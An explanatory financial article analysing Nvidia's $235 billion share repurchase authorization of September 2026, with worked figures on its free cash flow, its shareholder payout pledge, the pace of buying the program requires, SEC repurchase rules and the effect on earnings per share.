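# How Nvidia divides its cash: the $235 billion share repurchase program of September 2026

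## What Nvidia announced in September 2026

On 28 September 2026 the board of Nvidia, the California company that supplies the leading chips for artificial intelligence, authorized it to spend another $150 billion on buying back its own shares. About $85 billion remained from earlier approvals, which brought the total to $235 billion. The company expects to carry out the program through the fiscal year that ends on 30 January 2028, according to Newsday's *Nvidia's board increases chipmaker's share buyback plan by $150 billion* (2026), an Associated Press story from the day of the announcement. The authorization has no expiry date.

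A share repurchase, or buyback, is a company's purchase of its own shares. The board of directors, which shareholders elect, sets the amount the company may spend, called the authorization. Executives then decide when to buy and how much.

In a short statement, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive at the time, attributed the company's growth to a once-in-a-generation shift to AI. He said that cash generation gives Nvidia "the capacity to invest in the technologies that advance this transformation" and also to return capital to shareholders, and that the authorization "reflects our confidence in the long-term opportunity ahead." He put no figure on either use in the statement. The plan is hard to judge because a dollar that goes to a shareholder cannot also go to a supplier or a start-up.

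Huang has since stepped down. On 17 November, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer and interim chief executive, presented Nvidia's first results since his departure, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The authorization belongs to the board and did not lapse when he left. Nvidia reported in the same results that about $227.3 billion was still available on 25 October.

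### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia designs processors and, increasingly, the whole computer systems that house them. Its best-known product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first wanted this ability for video games, but it also suits AI training (building a model from data) and inference (running the trained model).

Games are now a small part of Nvidia's business. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue came from data centers, the large buildings full of computers where most AI work happens (Nvidia, 2026). The remaining $7.2 billion came from what Nvidia calls edge computing, which covers chips for personal computers, cars and robots. Nvidia sells data center operators processors, network switches and complete racks of equipment. Companies running its newest system, Vera Rubin,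 include Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and the specialist AI cloud CoreWeave.

Revenue rose again the next quarter, to $115.8 billion. Just over half of that, $60.1 billion, came from "hyperscale" customers, the largest operators of data centers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November filing with the US securities regulator. The money for the buyback therefore comes mostly from the AI construction boom, and much of it from a small group of buyers.

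Nvidia leaves most of the manufacturing to other companies, so it needs few factories of its own. In the July quarter it spent $2.7 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets, less than 3% of its revenue, and another $7.1 billion on research and development. Nvidia has a less obvious use for its profits than a company that builds its own plants or data centers, and that is part of why its choices attract so much attention.

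### What a company can do with spare cash

Capital allocation is a company's decision about how to use its cash. The basic choices are to pay it out as a dividend, buy back shares, or reinvest it in the business.

If a company has 100 shares and $10 of spare cash, and the rest of its business is worth $90, the whole company is worth $100 and each share is worth $1.

| Use of the $10 | Who gets the cash | Shares left | Value of each share afterwards |
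| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dividend | Every holder, 10 cents a share | 100 | 90 cents |
| Buyback at $1 a share | Only the holders who sell | 90 | $1.00 |
| Reinvestment | No holder | 100 | $1.05 if the project turns out to be worth $15; 95 cents if it is worth $5 |

If a company worth $100 pays out $10, its shareholders as a group end up with $10 in cash and a business worth $90, whether the payout is a dividend or a buyback. A dividend goes to every shareholder and doesn't change anyone's percentage of the company. In a buyback, only the shareholders who sell get cash, and those who keep their shares own a larger percentage. If the company buys back 10 of its 100 shares, someone who keeps 9 shares goes from owning 9% to owning 10%.

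Earnings per share also go up. If the business makes $9 a year, it earns 9 cents per share with 100 shares, and the same $9 comes to 10 cents per share with 90. The Associated Press story in Newsday lists raising earnings per share among the usual motives for buybacks, along with supporting the share price and signaling management's confidence.

The table assumes that the company pays exactly what its shares are worth, but in practice nobody knows what that is. If the price were $2, the $10 would buy only 5 shares, and the remaining 95 would split a $90 business, leaving each worth a little under 95 cents. The sellers would gain at the expense of the shareholders who stayed. If the price were 50 cents, the company would retire 20 shares and each of the other 80 would be worth about $1.13, so the remaining shareholders would gain at the sellers' expense. Dividends do not have this problem,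 because the company does not have to pick a price.

Reinvestment is the only one of the three that can either make the company itself worth more or waste the money outright. The textbook advice is to reinvest while there are projects worth more than they cost and return the rest to shareholders, so a generous payout can look like bad news. When Nvidia raised its dividend and added an earlier $80 billion to its repurchase authorization in May, Axios' *Nvidia announces a shower of cash* (2026) explained that Wall Street tends to read big increases in returned cash as a tacit admission that the company is running out of profitable investments.

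In *Nvidia adds $150 billion to its historic stock buyback*, written for the news site Semafor, Hoffman (2026) called the September plan Huang's bet that Nvidia could pay for large parts of the AI buildout and reward its shareholders at the same time. She wrote that other big technology companies have had to choose between the two. Alphabet, Google's parent, bought back $45 billion of its shares in 2025 but had bought back none in 2026 when she wrote the article.

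Both readings could be right, because a company can invest heavily and still have more cash than it can invest well. Whether Nvidia is in that position depends on how much cash it really generates and how much of that cash its other obligations will use. Huang's statement of confidence doesn't establish either amount.

### A ceiling, with a target date

The $235 billion authorization limits how much Nvidia can spend on repurchases but doesn't oblige it to buy any shares. The company can choose how quickly to buy, and the board can raise the limit again, as it has done twice in 2026. Nvidia owes shareholders a dividend once the board has declared it, but they have no such claim on the repurchase money. The next dividend, 25 cents a share, will be paid on 23 December 2026 to shareholders of record on 2 December.

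In September 2026, Nvidia announced that its board had approved another $150 billion for share repurchases, with no expiry date. Nvidia expects to use the money through fiscal 2028 but has not promised to. Even the expectation is a little loose, since a company could "execute" a program through January 2028 and still have money left in it. *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record $150 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL, gives the more natural reading, which is that Nvidia expects to spend the whole $235 billion over that period. If, say, $50 billion is unspent on 30 January 2028, Nvidia will have missed its forecast, but the $50 billion will still be available for repurchases.

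The $235 billion is also a balance that falls with every purchase. Nvidia's own figures make it possible to follow it:

- On 26 July 2026 about $99.0 billion remained.
- Just before the September increase the figure was about $85 billion ($235 billion less the new $150 billion), so Nvidia had used roughly $14 billion in nine weeks.
- On 25 October, four weeks after the increase, $227.3 billion remained.

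Nvidia spent $19.7 billion in cash on repurchases in the July quarter. At that rate, the $85 billion left under the old authorization would have lasted about another year, so the board did not have to act in September to keep the buying going. This suggests that Nvidia intended to buy faster or wanted to announce a large number to investors, and probably both.

### The fiscal calendar

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2027 runs from 26 January 2026 to 31 January 2027, and fiscal 2028 ends on 30 January 2028. About four months of fiscal 2027 remained on the day of the announcement, so "through fiscal 2028" meant about sixteen months.

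Nvidia's fiscal-year labels confuse even the trade press. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* covers the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which Nvidia calls the third quarter of fiscal 2027. Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended a year earlier, with about half the revenue.

Most of Nvidia's quarters last 13 weeks, but the one ending on 31 January 2027 has 14, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's forecast. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion for that quarter. Some of the increase over the previous quarter's $115.8 billion will come from the extra week, which makes the quarter about 8% longer. The extra week can also affect comparisons of cash flow and repurchases.

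### In what sense it was a record

Nvidia described the increase as the largest ever. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record US$150B as AI boom fuels growth* (2026) specifies that it was the largest increase any company had made to a repurchase program. The previous record was the $110 billion Apple approved in 2024. Nvidia's increase was $40 billion, or more than a third, larger.

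The right number for this comparison is $150 billion, because the $235 billion includes money the board had approved earlier. The record is for the amount authorized, not the amount either company later spent. It is not adjusted for inflation or company size, so it does not show that Nvidia plans to return a larger fraction of its value than Apple did.

Still, $150 billion was more than the market value of about 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, according to data from the financial information company LSEG published by KSL. The sum looks more modest relative to Nvidia's own size. Nvidia had 24.1 billion shares outstanding on 21 August, so the full $235 billion comes to a little under $10 per share. The share price rose about 2% on the day of the announcement.

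### Where the cash goes

Buybacks are only part of what Nvidia does with its money. Its cash has five main uses:

- **Buying back shares**, so that fewer remain and each one represents a larger portion of the company.
- **Offsetting the shares that employees receive as pay.** This draws on the same repurchases but has a different result. If the company with 100 shares had also given 10 new ones to its staff, its $10 buyback would only have brought the count back to 100.
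- **Dividends**, currently 25 cents a share each quarter.
- **Commitments to suppliers** for components and manufacturing capacity. These had reached $390 billion by the October quarter, well above the whole repurchase authorization, and unlike the authorization they are obligations.
- **Investments in customers and other AI companies.** In the July quarter alone Nvidia spent $15.8 billion on stakes in other businesses.

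## How much cash Nvidia generates and how much it promised to return

Nvidia made a profit of $118.0 billion in the six months to 26 July 2026, almost as much as the $120.1 billion it reported for the whole of fiscal 2026. Its free cash flow over the same six months was much lower, at $69.9 billion. The difference matters to shareholders because Nvidia has pledged to return 50% or more of its free cash flow "this year, next year, and beyond."

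### From revenue to profit

Nvidia's revenue for a quarter is the price of everything it delivered, including goods that customers haven't paid for yet. Revenue was $81.6 billion in the April quarter, $96.2 billion in the July quarter and $115.8 billion in the October quarter. Operating income, which is revenue minus the cost of the products and the company's running costs (mostly research), was $53.5 billion, $63.7 billion and $77.5 billion in the same quarters, or about two-thirds of revenue each time.

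Net income, the profit that headlines usually report, is operating income plus income from outside the business, minus tax. It was $58.3 billion in the April quarter, $59.7 billion in the July quarter and $65.3 billion in the October quarter. The April figure looks odd because it was higher than operating income, even though Nvidia recorded $11.6 billion of tax that quarter.

The explanation is $15.9 billion of gains on stakes in other companies, which Nvidia (2026) reported in its May results. When the value of such a stake rises, Nvidia records the increase as income whether or not it sells the stake. These paper gains added $7.8 billion in the July quarter. They were close to zero by October, when earnings were $2.70 a share by standard accounting rules and $2.68 by Nvidia's adjusted measure, which excludes the gains.

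The gains also obscure how fast the main business was growing. Between the April and July quarters, net income rose only 2%, but adjusted net income rose 18%, from $45.5 billion to $54.0 billion. Free cash flow fell by more than half over the same period.

### From profit to cash

Converting net income to cash means reversing every entry that changed profit without moving money, then including the payments and receipts that profit left out. The table shows this calculation for the April and July quarters, for which Nvidia has filed full quarterly reports.

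| $ billion | April quarter | July quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net income | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| Remove paper gains on stakes | −15.9 | −7.8 |
| Add back costs that used no cash, and deferred tax | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Increase in unpaid customer bills | −2.2 | −22.3 |
| Increase in inventory | −4.4 | −5.8 |
| Increase in prepaid expenses and other assets | −1.0 | −5.5 |
| Increase in what Nvidia itself had yet to pay | 11.2 | 2.9 |
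| **Cash from operations** | **50.3** | **24.1** |

(Rounding means that some columns in this section miss their totals by 0.1.)

The largest change is in unpaid customer bills, which grew from $40.7 billion to $63.1 billion during the July quarter. Nvidia counts a sale as revenue when it delivers, so a customer who pays two months later adds to profit before adding to cash. In Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, Kress attributed the increase to longer payment terms on large agreements with certain investment-grade customers, meaning companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The average wait for payment rose from 45 days to 60.

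With a 45-day wait, the July quarter's revenue would have left about $48 billion outstanding, so higher sales explain roughly $7 billion of the increase and the longer terms about $15 billion. Nvidia is in effect lending that $15 billion to its customers. If they pay, the only loss is the delay, during which Nvidia can't spend the money on anything else.

Similarly, Nvidia pays for chips and components when it buys them, but their cost reduces profit only when it sells the finished product. It was building up inventory in the July quarter ahead of the launch of Vera Rubin. Prepayments to suppliers use cash even earlier, before delivery. They are part of the $5.5 billion increase in prepaid expenses and other assets, but that line is too broad to show their exact size.

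Tax adds to the swings because Nvidia records the expense in the quarter when it earns the profit but may pay it in a later one. Kress attributed the fall in cash from operations between the April and July quarters to cash taxes and items such as unpaid bills and inventory. The fall seems to be seasonal, since cash from operations also fell between the same two quarters a year earlier, from $27.4 billion to $15.4 billion, while revenue rose. The April quarter probably overstates how much cash Nvidia generates and the July quarter understates it, so the half-year total is a better guide than either.

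Nvidia defines free cash flow as cash from operations minus purchases of property, equipment and intangible assets, and minus instalments of principal on such assets it has already acquired. These deductions came to $1.8 billion in the April quarter, leaving free cash flow of $48.6 billion, and $2.7 billion in the July quarter, leaving $21.3 billion.

### Where the cash went

Free cash flow doesn't subtract purchases of stakes in other companies or the tax Nvidia pays on behalf of employees when they receive shares. Nvidia spent a lot of cash on both in the first half of the year.

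| $ billion | April quarter | July quarter | First half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash from operations | 50.3 | 24.1 | 74.4 |
| Capital spending | −1.8 | −2.7 | −4.5 |
| **Free cash flow** | **48.6** | **21.3** | **69.9** |
| Share repurchases | −19.3 | −19.7 | −39.0 |
| Dividends | −0.2 | −6.0 | −6.3 |
| Taxes paid on employee shares | −2.1 | −2.4 | −4.5 |
| Purchases of stakes | −26.6 | −15.8 | −42.4 |
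| Sales of stakes | 0.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Acquisitions | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| New borrowing | 0.0 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Received from employee stock plans | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Payment relating to Groq, and other items | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| **Change in cash and debt securities** | **0.7** | **6.4** | **7.1** |

(Groq makes chips for AI inference. Nvidia lists the $2.9 billion payment among its financing items and not among its acquisitions.)

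In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia returned $45.3 billion to shareholders, which left $24.6 billion of its free cash flow. It also spent $35.2 billion on stakes, net of sales, so payouts and stakes together came to about 115% of free cash flow. In the first half of fiscal 2026, it spent only $1.2 billion on stakes.

Nvidia borrowed to make up the difference. In the July quarter it issued $25 billion of notes, a type of bond, for "general corporate purposes." Money from different sources mixes in the same accounts, so the borrowed money can't be assigned specifically to the buyback or the stakes. But Nvidia's free cash flow alone could not have covered both on this scale. Without the notes, its cash and debt securities would have fallen by about $18 billion over the half-year instead of rising by $7 billion.

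Kress's commentary is rosier and attributes the increase in cash and debt securities to higher free cash flow. That is reasonable for the comparison with July 2025, because free cash flow in that quarter was only $13.5 billion, but not for the comparison with April 2026. Free cash flow had dropped by $27 billion since April, and the increase in cash and debt securities was only about a quarter of what Nvidia had just borrowed.

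### Cash, securities and debt

Nvidia's balance sheet for 26 July shows $22.44 billion in "cash and cash equivalents," meaning money in the bank and very short-term holdings that are nearly as good. Nvidia held another $34.1 billion in marketable debt securities, which are bonds and similar loans that it can sell quickly at a fairly predictable price. In total, it had $56.6 billion readily available.

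The split between Nvidia's cash and its debt securities is a weak indicator of its finances. In the first half, cash and cash equivalents more than doubled from $10.6 billion, partly because the company let its debt securities shrink by about $5 billion.

Nvidia also owned $42.8 billion of publicly traded shares, or marketable equity securities. It can sell these too, and it raised $7.2 billion from selling stakes in the July quarter, but they are a poor substitute for cash because their prices move a lot and Nvidia bought many of them for business reasons. It would also be most likely to need the money in an AI downturn, when shares in other AI companies would probably be falling too. Another $51.2 billion was in non-marketable securities, such as stakes in private companies, which are even harder to sell.

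Nvidia owed $33.4 billion, up from $8.5 billion in January. Its cash and debt securities exceeded its debt by $23.2 billion, down from $41.2 billion six months earlier, even though the business produced almost $70 billion of free cash flow in that period.

Nvidia's total debt is less than half of its free cash flow for six months, so the company is not in financial trouble. But $56.6 billion would cover only a quarter of the repurchase authorization, so nearly all the money for the program has to come from future earnings or more borrowing. The balance sheet also leaves out most of what Nvidia has agreed to pay its suppliers. Those payments will mostly go through inventory and prepayments, so they will reduce free cash flow before Nvidia calculates the shareholders' half.

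### Has Nvidia kept its promise so far?

The pledge requires Nvidia to return at least half of its free cash flow. "This year, next year" most naturally means that each year must meet that minimum, and the calculations here assume the years are fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028. On this reading, a single quarter below half would not break the promise.

Nvidia's May results and August commentary give the amounts returned only in dollars. To check the pledge, an investor has to calculate the payout share, which is repurchases plus dividends, divided by free cash flow.

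| Period | Returned, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion | Payout share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April quarter | 19.6 | 48.6 | 40% |
| July quarter | 25.8 | 21.3 | 121% |
| First half | 45.3 | 69.9 | 65% |
| October quarter (free cash flow estimated) | 28.1 | 34 to 65 | 43% to 83% |
| First nine months (partly estimated) | 73.4 | 104 to 135 | 54% to 71% |

The amounts returned in the first two quarters come from the cash flow statements. Nvidia's rounded figures, about $20 billion and $26 billion, are slightly higher, probably because it pays for some shares a few days after buying them. The $28.1 billion for the October quarter is the total in Nvidia's November release.

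Nvidia usually files its quarterly report, Form 10-Q, on the day it announces results. In November it delayed the filing to "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*), so the October range in the table is an estimate that starts from profit. Paper gains were tiny that quarter, and in the July quarter non-cash costs roughly matched capital spending. If unpaid bills, inventory and similar items neither absorbed nor released cash, free cash flow would have been close to the $65 billion profit. If they absorbed about $31 billion, as in July, it would have been around $34 billion.

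Nvidia passes the test for the first nine months at either end of the range. It would have failed only if its free cash flow in the October quarter had exceeded $77 billion, about $12 billion more than its profit. That could happen if customers suddenly paid a lot of old bills, but it's unlikely.

The rise from 40% to 121% came mostly from the drop in free cash flow. Repurchases were almost the same in the April and July quarters, and the larger dividend added about $6 billion. Neither quarter alone is a good test of the pledge, because Nvidia would seem to be falling short in the April quarter and paying out more than it could afford in the July quarter.

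The full year is less certain. For the January quarter, Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the products) of 71% to 72%, and operating expenses of about $11.0 billion, according to TechPowerUp's reprint of the November release. At a tax rate of 17%, the middle of Nvidia's range, profit would be about $68 billion. If free cash flow matches profit in both the October and January quarters, it will total a little over $200 billion for fiscal 2027, half of which is about $101 billion. Nvidia would then have to return another $28 billion by the end of January, about the same as in the October quarter. If bills and inventory keep absorbing cash, it will need to return less.

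### What the forecast for fiscal 2028 implies

In its November results, Nvidia raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 revenue growth from 70% to approximately 75%. The new rate also applies to a higher fiscal 2027 base, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Kress repeated the forecast at a UBS technology conference on 1 December. She was no longer interim chief executive by then, because the board had reinstated Huang on 22 November, ten days after he resigned.

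The three reported quarters and the January forecast add up to revenue of $423.6 billion for fiscal 2027. Growth of 75% would take revenue to about $741 billion in fiscal 2028. Underlying growth would be slightly faster than 75%, because fiscal 2027 has an extra week.

Nvidia's recent quarterly forecasts have been cautious. It expected sales of $91 billion for the July quarter and $108 billion for the October quarter, and beat the midpoints by 6% and 7%. But a whole year is harder to forecast, and Kress gave a figure for sales, not cash.

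We can compare the $235 billion with the pledge by starting from 25 October, when $227.3 billion of the authorization remained. If Nvidia spent all of that by 30 January 2028 and paid five dividends of 25 cents on about 24.1 billion shares, or $30 billion in total, shareholders would receive about $257 billion over five quarters, and more if the dividend rose. For $257 billion to be exactly half of free cash flow, Nvidia would have to generate about $515 billion.

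Revenue over those five quarters would be about $871 billion if both forecasts hold. What remains is to guess how much of each dollar of revenue will become free cash flow. Nvidia's own recent figures provide some possibilities:

| Free cash flow as a share of revenue | Free cash flow over five quarters | Payout share if Nvidia spends the full authorization | Repurchases needed to reach 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
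| 22%, as in the July quarter | $192 billion | 134% | $66 billion |
| 39%, as in the first half of fiscal 2027 | $340 billion | 76% | $140 billion |
| 52%, if cash matches the profit implied by the January forecast | $453 billion | 57% | $196 billion |
| 59%, as in the April quarter | $514 billion | 50% | $227 billion |

The two middle rows are the most plausible, because July was an unusually bad quarter for cash and April was an unusually good one, and neither seems likely to repeat five times in a row. Rapid growth tends to hold the figure down, because customers' unpaid bills and inventory grow along with sales. The lower gross margin that Nvidia expects would also reduce it, as would more prepayments to suppliers.

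On most reasonable assumptions, the $235 billion is therefore more than the pledge requires. If Nvidia turns 39% of its revenue into free cash flow, it could return half of that cash and still have $87 billion of the authorization unspent in January 2028. If it spends the full authorization, as it expects to, it will return about three-quarters of the cash. The authorization would be too small only if Nvidia turned revenue into cash as well as it did in the April quarter, or if sales were well above the forecast.

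If Nvidia completes the full program, at 39% it would have about $83 billion left after paying shareholders. Buying stakes in other companies at the pace of the first half, net of stakes sold, would cost $88 billion over five quarters, and taxes on employee shares would cost another $11 billion. That would leave Nvidia about $16 billion short, which it could cover from savings or by borrowing again. At 52% it would have almost $200 billion left, enough to cover both expenses.

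## How the buyback works and the pace it requires

To spend the rest of its authorization by 30 January 2028, Nvidia would have to buy shares about twice as fast as it did in the October quarter. US market rules would easily allow that pace. The benefit to earnings per share is less certain because it depends on the price Nvidia pays.

### How Nvidia buys its shares

Most companies buy back shares on the open market. A broker places ordinary orders on the stock exchange, and the sellers usually don't know who is buying. In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July, Nvidia also lists private deals with individual shareholders, pre-arranged trading plans and "structured share repurchase agreements" as methods it may use, but does not break down its purchases by method.

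A pre-arranged plan protects a company from accusations of insider trading. Nvidia knows more about its business than the shareholders selling to it, so buying heavily just before announcing good results would take advantage of them. Under Rule 10b5-1 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company can give its broker written instructions at a time when it has no important unpublished information. The instructions set the amounts, dates and prices, or a formula for them, such as buying more when the price falls. The broker then follows the instructions whatever the company learns later.

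Nvidia used such a plan to buy 8 million shares for $1.5 billion from 26 January to 20 February 2026, according to the *Market for Registrant's Common Equity* section of its annual report. Its fiscal year had ended but it had not yet published the results, a period when companies without a plan usually don't buy back shares.

Heavy buying can also push up the share price, which could expose a company to a charge of manipulation. The SEC's Rule 10b-18 offers a "safe harbor," meaning protection from that charge for companies that meet four conditions each day:

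- They buy through only one broker or dealer.
- They don't make the first trade of the day or, for heavily traded shares like Nvidia's, buy in the last ten minutes.
- They pay no more than the highest current bid or the last sale price, whichever is higher, not counting their own orders.
- They buy no more than 25% of the average daily trading volume of the previous four weeks, with an exception for one large block a week.

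A company that exceeds these limits loses the protection for that day but hasn't necessarily broken the law.

The volume limit should not restrict Nvidia. To spend $227.3 billion over the roughly 317 trading days between 25 October 2026 and 30 January 2028, it would need to buy about $717 million of shares a day. The share price in late September was roughly $231, based on the average of $186.52 that Nvidia paid around the turn of the year and the gain of about 24% for the year that the Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement. At $231 a share, Nvidia would need to buy about 3.1 million shares a day. More than 100 million Nvidia shares traded on a typical day in 2025, and that volume would allow it to buy at least 25 million a day.

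An accelerated repurchase, the best-known kind of structured agreement, is faster. The company pays a bank up front, and the bank borrows shares from other investors and delivers most of them immediately. Over the following weeks or months, the bank buys shares in the market to replace the ones it borrowed. The average price over that period, usually less a small discount, determines how many shares the company gets in total. This would reduce Nvidia's share count sooner, but Nvidia would also have to pay sooner, and it had only $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities at the end of July.

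Shareholders learn about the purchases afterwards. The SEC requires companies to publish a table every quarter with the number of shares they bought each month, the average price and the amount still authorized. In 2023 it tried to require daily figures as well, but a federal appeals court threw out the rule that December. Nvidia's table for the July quarter shows how uneven the buying can be:

| Period | Shares bought, million | Average price | Cost, $ billion | Cost per week, $ billion |
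| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 April to 24 May | 28.7 | $214.32 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 25 May to 21 June | 7.2 | $211.29 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 22 June to 26 July | 58.5 | $202.40 | 11.8 | 2.4 |

(The costs are the number of shares multiplied by the average price.)

Nvidia's buying picked up just after it borrowed $25 billion in June, while the share price was falling. The monthly figures aren't enough to tell which of these, if either, led to the increase.

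Companies must also disclose when their executives adopt personal trading plans. In June, Kress adopted one to sell up to 375,439 shares from future stock awards, a count that includes the shares Nvidia will withhold for tax. At September's price those shares would be worth about $87 million, a tiny amount compared with the company's purchases.

### The authorization ledger

Nvidia began the July quarter with $38.5 billion of its authorization left. The board has since added $230 billion in two steps.

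| Date | Change, $ billion | Balance, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 April 2026 | | 38.5 |
| 18 May: the board adds to the authorization | +80.0 | 118.5, before the quarter's purchases |
| 27 April to 26 July: purchases | −19.5 | 99.0 |
| 27 July to late September: purchases | about −14 | about 85 |
| September: the board adds to the authorization | +150.0 | about 235 |
| Late September to 25 October: purchases | about −7.7 | 227.3 |

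Nvidia gives the July balance as about $99.0 billion in its August results and $99.3 billion in its quarterly report, a difference too small to matter here.

The board used to add smaller amounts to the authorization once a year, in August. The balances below come from OpenCapital's *Share Repurchase Authorization Limit*, a page of data from Nvidia's filings.

| Approved | Added, $ billion | Balance at the end of the previous quarter, $ billion |
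| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | 25 | 4.0 |
| August 2024 | 50 | 7.5 |
| August 2025 | 60 | 14.7 |

Each time, Nvidia had enough authorization left for roughly one more quarter of buying, so the board was just keeping the program going. In May 2026 Nvidia had enough for nearly two quarters, and in September for about a year. The authorization has therefore grown much faster than the purchases, so its size is a poor guide to how much Nvidia will buy in the next few months.

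### How fast Nvidia would have to buy

To spend $227.3 billion in the 66 weeks between 25 October 2026 and 30 January 2028, Nvidia would have to average $3.44 billion a week, or about $45 billion per 13-week quarter. That is more than two-thirds of the profit it made in the October quarter.

We estimate that Nvidia repurchased about $22 billion of its shares in the October quarter. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, including a dividend of 25 cents on about 24.1 billion shares, or $6.0 billion, which leaves $22.1 billion for repurchases. Nvidia also started the quarter with $99.3 billion of repurchase authorization, added $150 billion and ended with $227.3 billion, so it must have used $22.0 billion. The required pace is about twice that.

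Nvidia seems to have sped up its buybacks a little after the announcement. It spent about $7.7 billion in the last four weeks of the quarter. At that pace it would spend $25 billion over 13 weeks, compared with about $21 billion at the pace of the first nine weeks. The exact increase is uncertain because the $85 billion balance between the two periods is rounded. Even at the pace of the busiest five weeks of the July quarter, when it spent $11.8 billion, Nvidia would spend only $31 billion over 13 weeks.

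But Nvidia has increased its pace quickly before. It spent $3.7 billion on repurchases in the quarter to January 2026 and about $20 billion in the next quarter. Doubling that would be a smaller increase in percentage terms, though a slightly larger one in dollars.

Nvidia has given an end date for the program but no quarterly schedule. It says in its July-quarter report that repurchases are subject to "market conditions, operating requirements and other investment opportunities," and that it may suspend them at any time. A large deal with a supplier or an AI company could therefore slow the buyback.

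The January quarter has 14 weeks, so an even pace would mean repurchases of about $48 billion. If Nvidia keeps buying at the October quarter's rate, it will spend about $24 billion in the quarter and need to average $51 billion a quarter in fiscal 2028 to use up the balance by the end of that year. If it stays at the October rate through fiscal 2028, it will have spent $112 billion, and about half of the current balance will be left.

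### The effect on earnings per share

Besides leaving fewer shares to divide the profit, a buyback reduces the profit slightly, because the company no longer earns interest on the cash it spent. The formula needs five quantities:

- **E**, annual profit before the buyback
- **N**, the number of shares before the buyback
- **B**, the cash spent
- **P**, the price paid per share
- **r**, the annual return on the cash after tax

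Nvidia buys B ÷ P shares and gives up r × B of profit each year, so:

**New earnings per share = (E − r × B) ÷ (N − B ÷ P)**

The buyback raises earnings per share if this is more than E ÷ N. Multiplying both sides by the two share counts gives:

E × N − r × B × N > E × N − E × B ÷ P

The E × N terms cancel. Dividing what remains by B × N, and reversing the inequality because both sides are negative, leaves:

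**E ÷ (N × P) > r**

The left side is earnings per share divided by the share price, which investors call the earnings yield. Earnings per share therefore rise only if the earnings yield is higher than the after-tax return on cash. The size of the buyback affects how much they rise, but not whether they do.

Nvidia reported $540 million of interest income for the April quarter, when it held about $50 billion in cash and debt securities. That is an annual return of 4.3%, or about 3.6% after tax at a rate of 17%, the middle of the company's expected range.

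Multiplying the October quarter's profit of $65.3 billion by four gives $261 billion a year, or $10.84 for each of 24.1 billion shares. That quarter is a convenient basis because its profit included almost no paper gains from stakes in other companies.

At $231 a share, the earnings yield is 4.7%, which passes the test. Each share Nvidia retires leaves $10.84 of annual profit for the other shareholders, but the $231 would have earned $8.32 in interest after tax, so the net gain is about $2.50 per retired share. At that price, the full $235 billion would retire just over a billion shares. Divided among the remaining 23.1 billion shares, the total gain would add 11 cents, or 1%, to earnings per share.

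The table repeats the calculation at prices 30% lower and 30% higher. It also includes a higher-profit case, in which Nvidia meets its forecast of about $741 billion in revenue for fiscal 2028 and keeps 52% of it as profit, the margin its January-quarter forecast implies. Profit would then be $385 billion.

| Price paid | Shares retired | Earnings yield at the October rate | Change in earnings per share at the October rate | Change with forecast fiscal 2028 profit |
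| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $162 (30% lower) | 1.45 billion | 6.7% | +3.0% | +4.1% |
| $231 (September) | 1.02 billion | 4.7% | +1.0% | +2.1% |
| $300 (30% higher) | 0.78 billion | 3.6% | 0.0% | +1.1% |

These figures assume that Nvidia buys all the shares at once and issues no new ones. The purchases will take more than a year, so the average share count in fiscal 2028 will fall by less than the table implies, and new shares issued to employees will offset part of the reduction.

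Even so, the effect on earnings per share is small for such a large program. Ignoring the lost interest would make the gain at $231 a share look like 4.4%, more than four times the actual gain. At the October quarter's profit, buying shares at about $301 would produce no gain. Nvidia's revenue forecast for fiscal 2028 is 75% higher than its fiscal 2027 revenue, so business growth will matter far more to earnings per share than the buyback.

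If Nvidia borrowed to buy the shares, the cost would be the interest it pays. The $25 billion of notes it issued in June cost an average of 4.9% a year, or about 4.1% after tax. If Nvidia borrowed the full $235 billion at that rate, the gain at $231 would be 0.6%, and the break-even price would fall to about $266. It would probably borrow only part of the money, so the actual gain and break-even price should be between the results of the two calculations.

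A buyback can pass the break-even test and still be a bad deal. If a share were really worth $150 and Nvidia paid $231, earnings per share would still rise by 1%. The test only compares buying shares with holding cash and government bonds, so it is easy to pass when interest rates are low. A company can also lower this year's earnings per share by buying shares that later turn out to have been very cheap.

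### The 1% excise tax

Nvidia also pays a 1% federal excise tax on its repurchases. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 introduced the tax, which took effect at the start of 2023. It applies to the value of the shares a company repurchases in a year minus the value of the shares it issues, including those it gives to employees.

If Nvidia issued no new shares, the tax on $235 billion of repurchases would be $2.35 billion. But in the first half of fiscal 2027 it issued about 46 million shares to employees, after withholding some to cover their taxes. At the same rate, it would issue about 124 million between late September 2026 and January 2028, worth roughly $29 billion at the September price. That would reduce the tax to about $2.1 billion.

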